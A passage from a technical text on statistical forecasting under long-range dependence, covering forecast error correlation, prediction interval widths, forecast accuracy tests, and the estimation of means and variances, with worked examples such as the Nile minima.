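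Correlation between h-step errors at lag h or beyond means that the model has left out structure the forecaster could have used, because errors that far apart do not overlap. One-step errors never overlap, so correlation between them at any lag means the same thing. This makes them easier to check, whereas sixty consecutive ten-year errors include only six that do not overlap.

Under a correct long-memory model, the surprises are uncorrelated and the long-range dependence appears in the weights ψ(1), ψ(2), and so on. A surprise in the first step of a period changes the total for that period by the surprise multiplied by 1 + ψ(1) + ψ(2) + …, with one term for each step. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, this multiplier approaches 2 as the period gets longer. In an ARFIMA(0, d, 0) with d = 0.3, it is 2.2 over ten steps and 4.4 over a hundred, and it keeps growing. If the forecaster uses a model without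 these weights, the one-step errors are correlated instead. The total is about as uncertain in either case, but only the forecaster with the correct model gives an interval that allows for that uncertainty.

### Where the dependence comes from

Long-range dependence enters forecast errors most directly when a model treats dependent changes as independent. For example, a random walk with drift for log output treats growth as independent over time, so if growth has long memory, the model's one-step errors have the same autocorrelations as growth.

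Fitting a short-memory model removes only part of the long-range dependence. An AR(1) leaves the residuals r(t) = x(t) − φx(t − 1). At long lags, neighbouring autocovariances of x are almost equal, so the autocovariance of r is about (1 − φ)² times that of x, while the variance of r is (1 − φ²) times that of x. The residual autocorrelations at long lags are therefore about (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) times the original ones, which is 40% for an ARFIMA(0, d, 0) series with d = 0.3. They still decay at the same rate as the original ones, and their sum is still infinite.

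Fitting a short-memory model to a long-memory series may barely reduce the accuracy of the forecasts themselves. Vera-Valdés (2017), in *On Long Memory Origins and Forecast Horizons*, simulated ARFIMA series with d = 0.3, fitted fifteen models to 1,000 values at a time and forecast up to 300 steps ahead. The square root of the average absolute error over the first five steps was 0.933 for the correct type of model and 0.944 for a simple ARMA model. Over 300 steps, it was 1.003 and 1.007. The accuracy of single forecasts therefore gives a forecaster little reason to prefer the long-memory model, although the two models imply very different intervals for a 300-step total.

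Another source is Granger's mechanism, the adding together of many AR(1) series. Granger derived the strength of the resulting memory in a 1980 paper, reprinted as *Long Memory Relationships and the Aggregation of Dynamic Models* (2010). If a component has the coefficient α, its autocovariance at lag k is proportional to

α^k / (1 − α²)

A component with α close to 1 thus has both a longer memory and a larger variance than the others. Granger let α² vary across components according to a beta distribution, whose density near 1 is proportional to (1 − α²)^(q − 1). Averaging the autocovariances over this distribution gives a total whose autocovariances decay like k^(1 − q). Under long memory they decay like k^(2d − 1), so

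d = 1 − q/2

and the total is stationary with long memory if q is between 1 and 2.

A small share of slow components is enough to produce long-range dependence. With q = 1.4 (so d = 0.3) and the other parameter of the beta distribution set to 2, only about 1% of the components have a coefficient above 0.99, but they account for 29% of the variance of the total. The total's autocorrelation is 0.58 at lag 10, 0.26 at lag 100 and still 0.10 at lag 1,000. Strictly, long-range dependence requires infinitely many components, because the autocorrelations of a finite total eventually decay geometrically, at the rate of its slowest component. But if that component has a coefficient of 0.999, the eventual decay makes little difference at a 50-step horizon.

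Vera-Valdés points out that aggregation does not produce an exact ARFIMA model, because fractional differencing removes the long memory but does not leave an ARMA series. The same is true of a mechanism William Parke proposed in 1999, in which each shock lasts for a random time and then disappears. Two values k steps apart share only the shocks that survive from one to the other, so their covariance depends on how many shocks last that long. If the probability of surviving k steps falls like k^(2d − 2), the series has long memory. For d = 0.3, a shock is about 25 times less likely to last a thousand steps than a hundred. In the simulations, ARFIMA models still tended to forecast best at long horizons when the data came from one of these mechanisms, so a forecaster may not need to know which mechanism produced the data.

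Measurement is another source of long-range dependence, and the earliest on record. In 1895 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that observational errors tend to affect whole groups of consecutive observations, so averaging n of them reduces the error by less than a factor of √n. Karl Pearson tested this in 1902 with experiments that imitated astronomical observations. Each observer had a personal bias, but the errors within each series were also persistently correlated, so subtracting a constant for each observer would not have removed the correlation. In 1927 William Gosset, who published as "Student", reported that routine chemical analyses made close together tended to have similar errors, some of which lasted for days or weeks.

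Beran (1992) writes in *Statistical Methods for Data with Long-Range Dependence* that slowly decaying correlations often occur even when scientists take every precaution against dependence. Repeated weighings of a one-kilogram standard at the US National Bureau of Standards had autocorrelations that decayed like k^(−0.8) at lag k.

The harm from long-range dependence depends on what one is estimating. Kunsch, Beran and Hampel (1993), in *Contrasts under Long-Range Correlations*, note that it drastically affects estimates of an absolute constant, such as a mass. When an experimenter compares treatments in random order, however, the usual tests and confidence intervals remain approximately correct, though less efficient than they could be. A slow drift affects all the treatments about equally, so it mostly cancels when they are compared. Forecasters predicting a total over a long period cannot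 rely on this cancellation, because they cannot randomise the order of future years.

### Why residual checks miss it

The decay rate of the kilogram data corresponds to H = 0.6, since 2H − 2 = −0.8. This is not far above 0.5, and in fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.6, every autocorrelation beyond lag 10 is below 0.02. Yet the standard deviation of a 1,000-step total is 1,000^0.6, or 63, times that of a single step. The square-root rule gives 32, so its interval is half as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the total about 67% of the time. Lags beyond 10 account for more than two-thirds of the variance that the rule leaves out.

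Analysts usually check a forecasting model by computing the autocorrelations of its residuals and comparing each with the limits ±1.96/√n, where n is the number of residuals. If the residuals are independent, about 95% of the autocorrelations fall within the limits. With 100 residuals the limits are ±0.20, and even the lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.149 would typically fall within them. With 1,000 residuals the limits are ±0.062, and the autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2 should exceed them. An analyst who sees this will probably add an autoregressive term. The table shows the autocorrelations before and after the term is added.

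| Lag | Autocorrelation, H = 0.6 | After fitting an AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Now all the expected autocorrelations are within the limits. A joint test of the first twenty, such as the Ljung–Box test, has more power than testing each one separately, but by a rough calculation it would still detect the remaining dependence less than a third of the time. The analyst would normally accept the model. Its interval for the 1,000-step total is 16% wider than the square-root rule's, but it should be 100% wider. A nominal 95% interval from the model would contain the total about 75% of the time.

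More data helps only slowly. The analyst would need more than 10,000 observations for the original autocorrelation at lag 10 to reach the limits on average, and more than 400,000 at lag 100. Residual checks work well for their usual purpose of finding structure that would improve the next few forecasts. A correlation of 0.02 is useless for that, so it is reasonable that such a check doesn't flag it. But hundreds of these correlations add up in a long total, so passing the check is weak evidence that the interval for the total is wide enough.

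### Dependence in forecast losses

Long memory also makes it harder to tell which of two forecasts is better. The standard method, the Diebold–Mariano test, uses the loss differential, which is the squared error of one forecast minus the squared error of the other at each date. The test divides the average loss differential by its estimated standard error and checks whether the result is too far from zero to be due to chance. Kruse and colleagues worked out when long memory in the target or the forecasts carries over to the loss differential and how this affects the test.

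A simple case shows how it happens. Let annual growth y vary around a mean of 2.5%, with long memory. One forecaster always predicts 2% and another always 3%. The loss differential is

(y − 2)² − (y − 3)² = 2(y − 2.5)

The loss differential has mean zero, so the forecasters are equally good in the long run. But it is a linear function of growth, so it has the same autocorrelations. The 3% forecast looks clearly better during a few decades of high growth, and the 2% forecast does during a few decades of low growth.

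In this example, the squared error has the full memory of the forecast error if the forecast is biased. Suppose a forecast error is the sum of a constant bias b and a part v that varies around zero. The squared error is then b² + 2bv + v². The middle term has the full memory of v and disappears only if the forecast is unbiased. If v is normal, the autocorrelations of v² are the squares of those of v, so they decay twice as fast. The memory parameter falls from d for v to 2d − 0.5 for v², or to zero if d is 0.25 or less. Kruse and colleagues prove corresponding results for the loss differential. If the two forecasts have different biases, the loss differential has at least as much memory as the target. If both are unbiased, it has less, and it may have none if the forecasts follow the slow swings of the target closely enough. Exact unbiasedness is hard to achieve in practice because errors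 in estimating a model's parameters tend to bias its forecasts.

The standard error in the usual test assumes that the autocorrelations of the loss differential have a finite sum. With long memory they do not, so the standard error understates how much the average over T dates varies, by a growing factor as T increases. The probability that the test rejects equal accuracy when two forecasts are equally good therefore tends to 1. In simulations with d = 0.4, even with only 50 observations, a test that should have rejected 5% of the time did so about 65% of the time. A variant designed for strongly correlated data still rejected about 40% of the time.

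Kruse and colleagues then applied versions of the test that allow for long memory to forecasts of stock market volatility. Earlier researchers had found that forecasts 22 trading days ahead improve if the model includes the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. In data on the S&P 500 index from 1996 to 2015, adding the VIX to a standard model reduced the mean squared error from 0.292 to 0.269. The usual test statistic was about 3, well above the 1.645 needed for significance. But the loss differential had a memory parameter of about 0.2, and one of the robust statistics was only between 0.9 and 1.2. With another measure of loss, the evidence for the VIX mostly held up in one of the three models they tried. An 8% reduction in squared error is still the best estimate of what the VIX adds to the standard model, but it is less certain than the usual test implies, because the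 nearly 4,000 daily forecasts contain far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

Memory also depended on the forecast horizon. In a second comparison, on sudden price jumps, the estimated memory of the loss differential was at most 0.13 for forecasts one and five days ahead, but about 0.35 for forecasts 22 days ahead. The overlap of h-step errors should produce this pattern. As h grows, the error of even an optimal forecast includes more of the target's past shocks, with their slowly declining weights, and the error's autocorrelations approach those of the target.

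*Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) extends the analysis to the squared errors of a single forecast. Long memory produces slow swings in these errors, so a long run of large errors can look like a lasting loss of accuracy when it is only one of those swings. The paper develops a test that accounts for this and applies it to European and US electricity prices.

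## How interval width grows with the horizon

How fast a prediction interval widens depends on what is being forecast as well as on the dependence between errors. Under long-range dependence, the interval for a total widens faster than the square-root rule implies, but the interval for a single future value of a stationary series soon almost stops widening. To separate these effects from estimation error, we assume that the errors are normal and that the forecaster knows their mean, standard deviation s and exponent H. Estimating any of these widens the interval further.

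### Totals, levels and averages

Fractional Gaussian noise is the simplest case, because the standard deviation of its h-step total is exactly sh^H. The 95% interval for the total is the forecast plus or minus 1.96sh^H, and the same margin applies to the level of a series whose changes are fractional Gaussian noise. For the h-step average, the margin is 1.96sh^(H − 1). The table gives these margins as multiples of the one-step margin, 1.96s. The last column shows how often a nominal 95% interval from the square-root rule would contain a hundred-step total.

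| H | Total, h = 10 | Total, h = 100 | Average, h = 10 | Average, h = 100 | Coverage of the square-root interval, h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 63 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 24% |

Averaging over a longer period still narrows the interval, but very slowly when H is high. Halving its width requires a horizon four times as long under independence, 32 times as long when H = 0.8 and 1,024 times as long when H = 0.9.

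In the earlier example, where the economy's annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95% interval for output in 25 years runs from 18% below the forecast to 22% above it under independence. With H = 0.7 it runs from 31% below to 45% above, and with H = 0.8 from 40% below to 67% above. The margin of error for average annual growth over the 25 years is 0.8, 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points in the three cases, respectively.

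Other series with long-range dependence approach the same rate of growth. At long lags their autocorrelations are close to ck^(2H − 2) for some constant c. Putting this into the formula for the variance of a total, and replacing the sum over lags by an integral from 0 to h, gives

2cs² ∫ (h − k) k^(2H − 2) dk = s² h^(2H) × c / [H(2H − 1)]

The separate variances add only a term proportional to h, which becomes negligible as h grows. For fractional Gaussian noise, c equals H(2H − 1), so the last factor is 1. For an ARFIMA(0, d, 0) series with d = 0.3, it is 0.90, so the interval for a long total is about 5% narrower. The correlations at short lags therefore change the width by a constant factor but do not change the exponent. Diebold and Lindner (1996), in *Fractional integration and interval prediction*, used this growth in the variance of sums as an argument for fractional models and illustrated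 it with forecasts of real interest rates.

Engineers at Bellcore, an American telecommunications laboratory, recorded the traffic on a local computer network. *On the Use of Fractional Brownian Motion* (Norros, 1995) reports that the variance of the amount sent in a time interval grew as a power of the interval's length, with an exponent between 1 and 2, over about six orders of magnitude. Independent traffic would have given an exponent of 1. Norros examined two of the recordings and found power-law growth in both, but in the recording of traffic to and from the outside world, the amounts were far from normally distributed. A normal model with the right variance would have made almost half of them negative. The exponent H describes how the standard deviation grows, but the multiplier 1.96 is correct only if the distribution is also close to normal.

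The same scaling applies to the largest fall from a previous peak. In *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, Landolfi (2026) simulated trading strategies over 750 days, changing H while keeping the mean and standard deviation of daily returns fixed. For H of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the spread of the final result was 1.9, 3.8 and 7.3 times what the square-root rule implies. The 90th percentile of the largest fall was 2.0, 4.0 and 8.0 times its value under independence. Almost all of the extra risk therefore came from the wider spread of cumulative returns.

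Landolfi then fixed the spread at the end of the three years instead, and the result reversed. With H = 0.8, the largest fall was 0.31 times as large as under independence, since a path with long memory reaches a given spread more smoothly. The square-root rule can therefore also make intervals too wide, if a forecaster uses it to scale down a good estimate of long-run uncertainty. If H = 0.8 and the interval for a fifty-year total is correct, the rule would make the ten-year interval about 60% too wide.

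### How much the past helps

These widths apply to a forecaster who always predicts the long-run mean. Under long memory, using past values improves the forecast, because a run of low values makes later values likely to be low. It shifts the interval's centre and narrows it, but does not change how fast the interval widens as the horizon grows.

The ARFIMA(0, d, 0) model shows why. Once the forecaster knows the whole past, only the future shocks are uncertain. A shock with j steps left to run changes the total by its own size multiplied by 1 + ψ(1) + … + ψ(j). For large j this multiplier is close to j^d / Γ(1 + d), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Squaring the multipliers and adding them over h steps gives an error variance that grows like h^(2d + 1), which is h^(2H). A forecaster who ignores the past has an error variance that grows with the same exponent,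 and the ratio of the two variances approaches

Γ(1.5 − H) / [Γ(H + 0.5) Γ(2 − 2H)]

This factor comes from the theory of fractional Brownian motion. *On the prediction of fractional brownian motion* (Gripenberg and Norros, 1996) solved the prediction problem for H above 0.5. *Wiener-Chaos Approach to Optimal Prediction* (Alpay and Kipnis, 2014) gives the error variance for every H between 0 and 1, which simplifies to the factor above times h^(2H). If the past were observed continuously, the factor would be the same at every horizon, because the process looks alike on all timescales. With yearly data, the factor is a limit approached as the total covers more years. In the ARFIMA model with d = 0.3, the past reduces the variance to 76% for one step and 67% for a ten-step total, and the limit is 65%.

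| H | Remaining variance | Remaining width | Total at h = 100, past ignored | Total at h = 100, past used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 92% | 25 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 65% | 81% | 40 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 60% | 63 | 38 |

Using the past therefore does little to make the square-root rule accurate. With H = 0.8, the interval for a hundred-step total is still more than three times as wide as the rule implies. Using the past narrows the interval most when H is very high, which partly offsets the faster growth in width. At ten steps, a forecaster who uses the whole past gets an interval about as wide with H = 0.9 as with H = 0.8.

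The reduction in width does not depend on the past values. Sottinen and Viitasaari (2016) show in *Prediction Law of fractional Brownian Motion* that the observed path determines the centre of the forecast distribution but not its variance, which depends only on H, the length of the record and the horizon. An extreme decade therefore shifts the forecast for the next decade but leaves its interval as wide as it would be after an ordinary decade.

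Most of the benefit of knowing the past comes from a stretch about as long as the horizon. Norros plotted the remaining variance against the length of the record for H = 0.9 and found little difference between knowing a stretch as long as the horizon and knowing the whole past. His rule of thumb was to predict the next second from the latest second and the next minute from the latest minute. Hirchoren and Arantes (1998), in *Predictors for the discrete time fractional Gaussian processes*, confirmed this rule for data observed at separate time steps. The best weights on such a record are highest at both ends, because the latest values are closest to the future and the oldest ones carry information about the unobserved period before them.

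With H = 0.8, the totals of two successive centuries correlate at 0.52, so a crude forecast from the past century's average alone removes 27% of the variance of the next century's total. A forecast from the entire past would remove 35%. Sottinen and Viitasaari prove that, as the record becomes short relative to the horizon, this reduction shrinks like the ratio of record to horizon raised to the power 2 − 2H. For H = 0.8 the power is 0.4, so once the record is much shorter than the horizon, a record a tenth as long gives about 40% of the reduction. These results assume that the forecaster knows the long-run mean, without which it is hard to tell whether the past century was below average.

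### A single future value

A forecaster predicting one future value of a stationary series can always use the mean, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96s at any horizon, where s is the standard deviation of the series. The best forecast cannot do worse than this, and its interval starts out narrower and widens towards that bound. The usual claim that long memory widens long-horizon intervals is therefore false in this case.

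In the ARFIMA(0, d, 0) model, the variance of an h-step forecast error is the variance of a shock times the sum of the first h squared weights, from 1 to ψ(h − 1)². As h increases, it approaches the variance of the series. For a one-step forecast, its share of that variance is

Γ(1 − d)² / Γ(1 − 2d)

With d = 0.3 this is 76%, so the one-step interval is 13% narrower than the bound. An AR(1) with φ = 0.49 gives the same one-step reduction, so the two models are easy to compare at longer horizons.

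| Steps ahead | Share of variance, ARFIMA | Width relative to bound | Share of variance, AR(1) | Width relative to bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.87 | 76% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.91 | 94% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.94 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.98 | 100% | 1.00 |

The error variance at horizon h falls short of its bound by the sum of the squared weights from ψ(h) onwards. Since ψ(j)² shrinks like j^(2d − 2), this gap shrinks like h^(2d − 1). With d = 0.3, it falls by about 60% each time the horizon grows tenfold. In an AR(1), the gap is multiplied by φ² at every step. *Linear Prediction of Long-Memory Processes* (2007) makes the same comparison for ARMA models in general, whose error variance approaches the bound exponentially fast. It concludes that, given an infinite past, forecasting many steps ahead is more worthwhile for a long-memory series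 than for an ARMA series.

With d = 0.3, the gain is small after the first few steps, but it is larger near the limit of stationarity. With d = 0.45, the forecast error variance is only 27% of the variance of the series one step ahead, and still only 55% a hundred steps ahead. The interval for a single value a century ahead would then be a quarter narrower than the bound.

In the growth example with d = 0.3, the margin for growth in a single year is 3.4 points one year ahead and 3.7 points ten years ahead, and it stays below 3.9 at every horizon. For total growth over the next ten years, the same model gives a margin of 19 points even when the forecaster uses the whole past, compared with 12 under independence. Applying the h^H rule to growth in the hundredth year alone would make the interval about 40 times too wide.

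The bound holds only for a stationary series. If growth has long memory, the interval for even a single future level of log output widens as h^H, because the growth errors accumulate in the level.

### A constant factor under short-range dependence

At moderate horizons, short-range dependence can widen the interval for a total about as much as long-range dependence does. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.6, the interval is 1.80 times as wide at ten steps as the square-root rule implies, and this factor approaches √(1.6/0.4) = 2 as the horizon grows. For fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.8, the factor is 2.00 at ten steps, so choosing the wrong one of these two models would change the width at that horizon by only about 10%. At a hundred steps, the factor is 1.98 for the AR(1) and 3.98 for fractional Gaussian noise, and at a thousand steps the factors are 2.00 and 7.9. An accurate estimate of the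 width at ten steps is therefore not enough to determine the width at a hundred.

The two kinds of dependence also differ in how much past values reduce the variance of a future total. In the AR(1), knowing the latest value reduces the variance of a ten-step total by 7% and that of a hundred-step total by 0.6%. Under long memory with H = 0.8, knowing past values reduces the variance by about a third at both horizons.

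### Forecasts of technology costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran the largest test of such a constant factor, using 53 products whose costs had fallen significantly, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. From each possible past year, they forecast later costs by continuing the average change of the previous five years, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. To pool the errors across products, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the changes in the same five years.

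The squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been if yearly changes were independent. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess by letting part of each shock repeat a year later, so that the change in cost in year t is

μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

where μ is the drift and the v are independent shocks. Successive changes then have a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), and changes further apart have none. Over long horizons the variance of the accumulated shocks is multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors across the whole range of horizons. It gives a factor of 1.9 for the variance, so the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. In simulations of the same forecasting procedure, the errors expected with θ = 0 were clearly too small.

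The correction matters for the less likely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond's data on solar panels ended in 2013, when prices had been falling by about 10% a year. They estimated a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Setting θ = 0 in their formula lowers that probability to 1.3% without changing the central forecast.

The individual series gave a much lower θ, about 0.25 on average, which would make long-horizon intervals only about 20% wider. One likely reason for a value of this size is that many of the costs are yearly averages. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that changes in the yearly averages of a random walk are correlated even when the underlying changes are independent. For a finely sampled random walk the correlation is 0.25, equivalent to θ = 0.27. Averaging does not explain the rest of the excess in the forecast errors, though individual estimates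 from series of 15 or 20 years are poor. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extends a similar correction to forecasts that relate a product's cost to its cumulative production.

Farmer and Lafond had expected long memory to be a plausible explanation, since technologies change in ways that ordinary stationary models do not capture. They did not pursue it because the errors grew with the horizon as the simpler model predicted, and they saw "no strong support" for another rate of growth. This is a fair reading of the data, but the test was weak. When the drift is estimated from only five changes, error in that estimate accounts for 80% of the predicted error variance at 20 years if the shocks are independent. That part grows with the square of the horizon whether or not the shocks have long memory, so differences in how the shocks accumulate are hard to detect.

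A rough calculation shows that the two models would give similar results. If yearly changes were fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.7, the same procedure would produce squared errors about 1.7 times the prediction for independent changes at 5 years and 2.1 times at 20. With θ = 0.63, the ratios are about 2.0 and 2.1. The ratios differ mainly at short horizons, where an ARFIMA model could adjust the correlations separately. The technology data therefore support a constant factor as an adequate correction up to 20 years, but provide little evidence about 50.

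### When H is below 0.5

If H is below 0.5, the series is anti-persistent, meaning that low values tend to follow high ones, and intervals for totals are narrower than the square-root rule implies. With H = 0.3, the interval for a hundred-step total is 4 times as wide as the one-step interval, instead of 10. The interval for a hundred-step average is 0.04 times as wide as the one-step interval, instead of 0.10.

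The exponent falls below 0.5 only if the autocorrelations at positive lags add up to exactly −0.5. The autocorrelations at positive and negative lags then sum to −1, which cancels the 1 at lag zero, so no part of the variance grows in proportion to h. Negative correlation alone is not enough. An AR(1) with φ = −0.6 halves the width of the interval for a long total, but the width still grows with the square root of the horizon.

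Differencing automatically produces this exact balance, which would be a strange coincidence in most natural series. *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series* identifies differencing too many times as a frequent cause of anti-persistence. Suppose that log output deviates from a fixed trend independently each year. Its yearly changes then have a correlation of −0.5 at lag 1 and none at longer lags. Apart from trend growth, their total over h years is the last deviation minus the first, so its uncertainty does not grow with h. More generally, differencing lowers d by one. If a log level has d = 0.8, its growth rate has d = −0.2, so H = 0.3.

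With H = 0.3, knowing past values also reduces the variance of a total, to 89% of what it would otherwise be, because a forecaster can expect part of a recent rise to reverse. In Landolfi's simulations with H = 0.4, the spread after 750 days was 0.52 times the value given by the square-root rule, and the largest fall was 0.54 times as large as under independence.

A forecaster needs good evidence that H is below 0.5 before narrowing an interval on that basis. If H is 0.5 but the forecaster assumes 0.4, the interval for a hundred-step total is 37% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the outcome only 78% of the time.

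## How an estimated mean and variance widen the interval further

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the long-run mean and standard deviation of a series from its record. Long-range dependence makes both estimates worse. The sample mean varies far more than the usual formula implies, which can center the interval in the wrong place. The sample standard deviation tends to be too small, which makes the interval too narrow. Suppose first that the series is fractional Gaussian noise with a known H and an unknown standard deviation σ.

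### The variance of a sample mean

The mean of n observations is their total divided by n, and the total has variance σ²n^(2H). Dividing by n² gives

Var(sample mean) = σ² n^(2H − 2)

With H = 0.5, the variance of the sample mean is σ²/n. Koutsoyiannis, in *Climate change, Hurst phenomenon, and hydrologic statistics* (2003), gives an example with 100 years of data. The standard error of the mean is σ/10 under independence, but σ/2.5 with H = 0.8. Reducing it to σ/10 with H = 0.8 would take 100,000 years of observations. Weighting the data differently would not help much, because the plain average is already close to the best linear unbiased estimator.

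The effective sample size, n′, is the number of independent observations that would fix the mean equally well. Setting σ²/n′ equal to the variance above gives

n′ = n^(2 − 2H)

For estimating the mean, 100 observations with H = 0.8 are about as informative as six independent ones. Doubling the record raises this effective sample size by only 32%. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, the effective sample size of a long record is about a third of its length, so it doubles when the record does.

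In *Statistical analysis of hydroclimatic time series* (2007), Koutsoyiannis and Montanari applied this formula to temperature records for the northern hemisphere. The longest, a reconstruction covering 1,979 years, had an effective sample size of about three. For the instrumental record from 1856 to 2005, they estimated H at 0.93, which gives the 150 years an effective sample size of about two. An AR(1) model fitted to the same record gives 14. The warming trend in the instrumental data probably raises the estimate of H, but the reconstructions gave an average H of 0.91 even for the years from 1400 to 1855.

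For a single value in the distant future, the variance of the forecast error is close to σ²(1 + 1/n′). With 100 observations, estimating the mean widens the prediction interval by 0.5% under independence and by up to 8% with H = 0.8. In *Error evolution patterns in multi-step ahead streamflow forecasting* (2018), Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis simulated long-memory series with d = 0.3 and forecast 50 steps ahead with 16 methods. The errors were generally smaller when the methods learned from 300 values than from 100. This effect is in the same direction, although a longer record also improves the estimates of the other parameters.

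### Why a short record understates its own spread

The usual sample variance, S², adds up the squared deviations from the sample mean and divides by n − 1. The sample mean lies closer to the data than the true mean does, so the deviations from it are too small. Their squares add up to the squared deviations from the true mean, minus n times the squared error of the sample mean. On average this is nσ² − nσ²n^(2H − 2), so

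average S² = σ² (1 − n^(2H − 2)) × n/(n − 1)

Under independence the last two factors cancel, which is why we divide by n − 1. With n = 30 and H = 0.9 their product is 0.51, so the sample variance is on average about half the true variance. This happens because slow swings in the series raise or lower all 30 values together. The sample mean moves with them, so deviations from it leave out most of this movement.

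| H | n′ for n = 30 | n′ for n = 100 | n′ for n = 1,000 | Average S²/σ², n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 7.7 | 16 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

A forecaster with 30 observations and H = 0.9 who uses S in place of σ gets an interval about 29% too narrow. Even if everything else were right, a nominal 95% interval would contain the outcome only about 84% of the time.

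If H is known, multiplying S² by (n − 1)/(n − n^(2H − 1)) removes the bias. The corrected estimate still varies from one record to another, but at moderate H it doesn't vary much more than it would with independent observations. A formula that Koutsoyiannis fitted to simulations gives a standard error of about 9% for a standard deviation estimated from 100 observations with H = 0.8, compared with 7% under independence.

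The sample autocorrelations are also biased downwards, because they use deviations from the sample mean. In fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.8, the true autocorrelation is 0.25 at lag 5 and 0.19 at lag 10. In a record of 100 values, the usual estimates would average about 0.11 and 0.04. Koutsoyiannis found in simulations that the estimates fell to zero at lags between 5 and 10, which could lead an analyst to mistake the series for one with short memory. A forecaster with a short record therefore tends to underestimate both the spread of the series and its dependence, and the low estimate of dependence makes the error in the spread harder to notice.

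Koutsoyiannis also generated ten series of 100 values with H = 0.8 and estimated the distribution of yearly values from each. More than half of the estimated curves went outside the classical 95% confidence band. All ten stayed inside a band three to five times as wide, which allowed for the dependence. Because the data came from the assumed model, this confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real rivers.

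### The gap between past and future averages

Suppose that a forecaster uses the average of the past n values as the forecast for the average of the next h. The error is the gap between the two averages. Its variance is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance follows from the variances of totals. The total of all n + h values has variance σ²(n + h)^(2H), which must equal the variance of the past total plus that of the future total plus twice their covariance. Solving for the covariance and dividing by nh to turn totals into averages gives

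Var(gap) = σ² { h^(2H − 2) + n^(2H − 2) − [(n + h)^(2H) − n^(2H) − h^(2H)]/(nh) }

The first term comes from the variability of the future average and the second from the error in the estimated mean. The last term reduces the variance, because a past average above the true mean tends to be followed by a future average that is also above it. Under independence the last term is zero, and the variance is σ²(1/h + 1/n).

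The table gives the standard deviation of the gap, in units of σ, for a record of 100 values. The last column is for a forecaster who knows the true mean and always forecasts it.

| H | h = 10 | h = 30 | h = 100 | h = 100, true mean as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

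When the record is as long as the horizon, having to estimate the mean makes the hundred-step interval 41% wider under independence. With H = 0.9, the past average is a better forecast than the true mean, because it reflects the slow swing that the series is currently in. The same is true for any H above about 0.79.

A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who knows both the true mean and the whole past. With H = 0.8, that forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.32σ, so the forecaster with 100 observations needs an interval about 22% wider. The percentage increase is smaller than under independence, but it applies to an interval already more than three times as wide.

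In the earlier example, where annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, suppose the forecaster estimates mean growth from the past 50 years. The 95% margin for average growth over the next 25 years is then 1.0 point under independence, 1.6 with H = 0.7 and 1.9 with H = 0.8. The margin for the logarithm of output after 25 years is 25 times as large, because an error in mean growth accumulates every year.

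Koutsoyiannis and Montanari tested whether the climate had changed by comparing averages over two periods of equal length. To show how much dependence matters, they considered a large hypothetical difference between the two averages. In a stable climate with independent years, a difference at least that large would have a probability of only 10^(−15). With long memory and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring years, the probability rises to about 1 in 100. This calculation still treats H as known, and they expected a full test to find the change even less significant.

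### The Nile minima

The 663 annual minima of the Nile make a good example because the record is so long. Suppose that H = 0.84 and that the record is homogeneous, and take the average of the record as a forecast for the average of the next hundred years. The terms in the formula are

Var(gap) = σ² (0.229 + 0.125 − 0.186) = 0.168σ²

The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.41σ, compared with 0.11σ under independence. The 95% interval is the past average plus or minus 0.80σ, compared with 0.21σ in the classical calculation. If the long-memory model is right, the classical interval contains the next century's average only about 39% of the time.

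The effective sample size is about eight, so more than six centuries of measurements estimate the mean about as precisely as eight independent years would. A forecaster who knew the true mean and the entire past could reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.35σ. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the coming century itself, and a longer record would do little to narrow the interval. The standard deviation is also not very sensitive to H, rising from 0.34σ with H = 0.78 to 0.46σ with H = 0.90.

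### Forecasts for a Greek river basin

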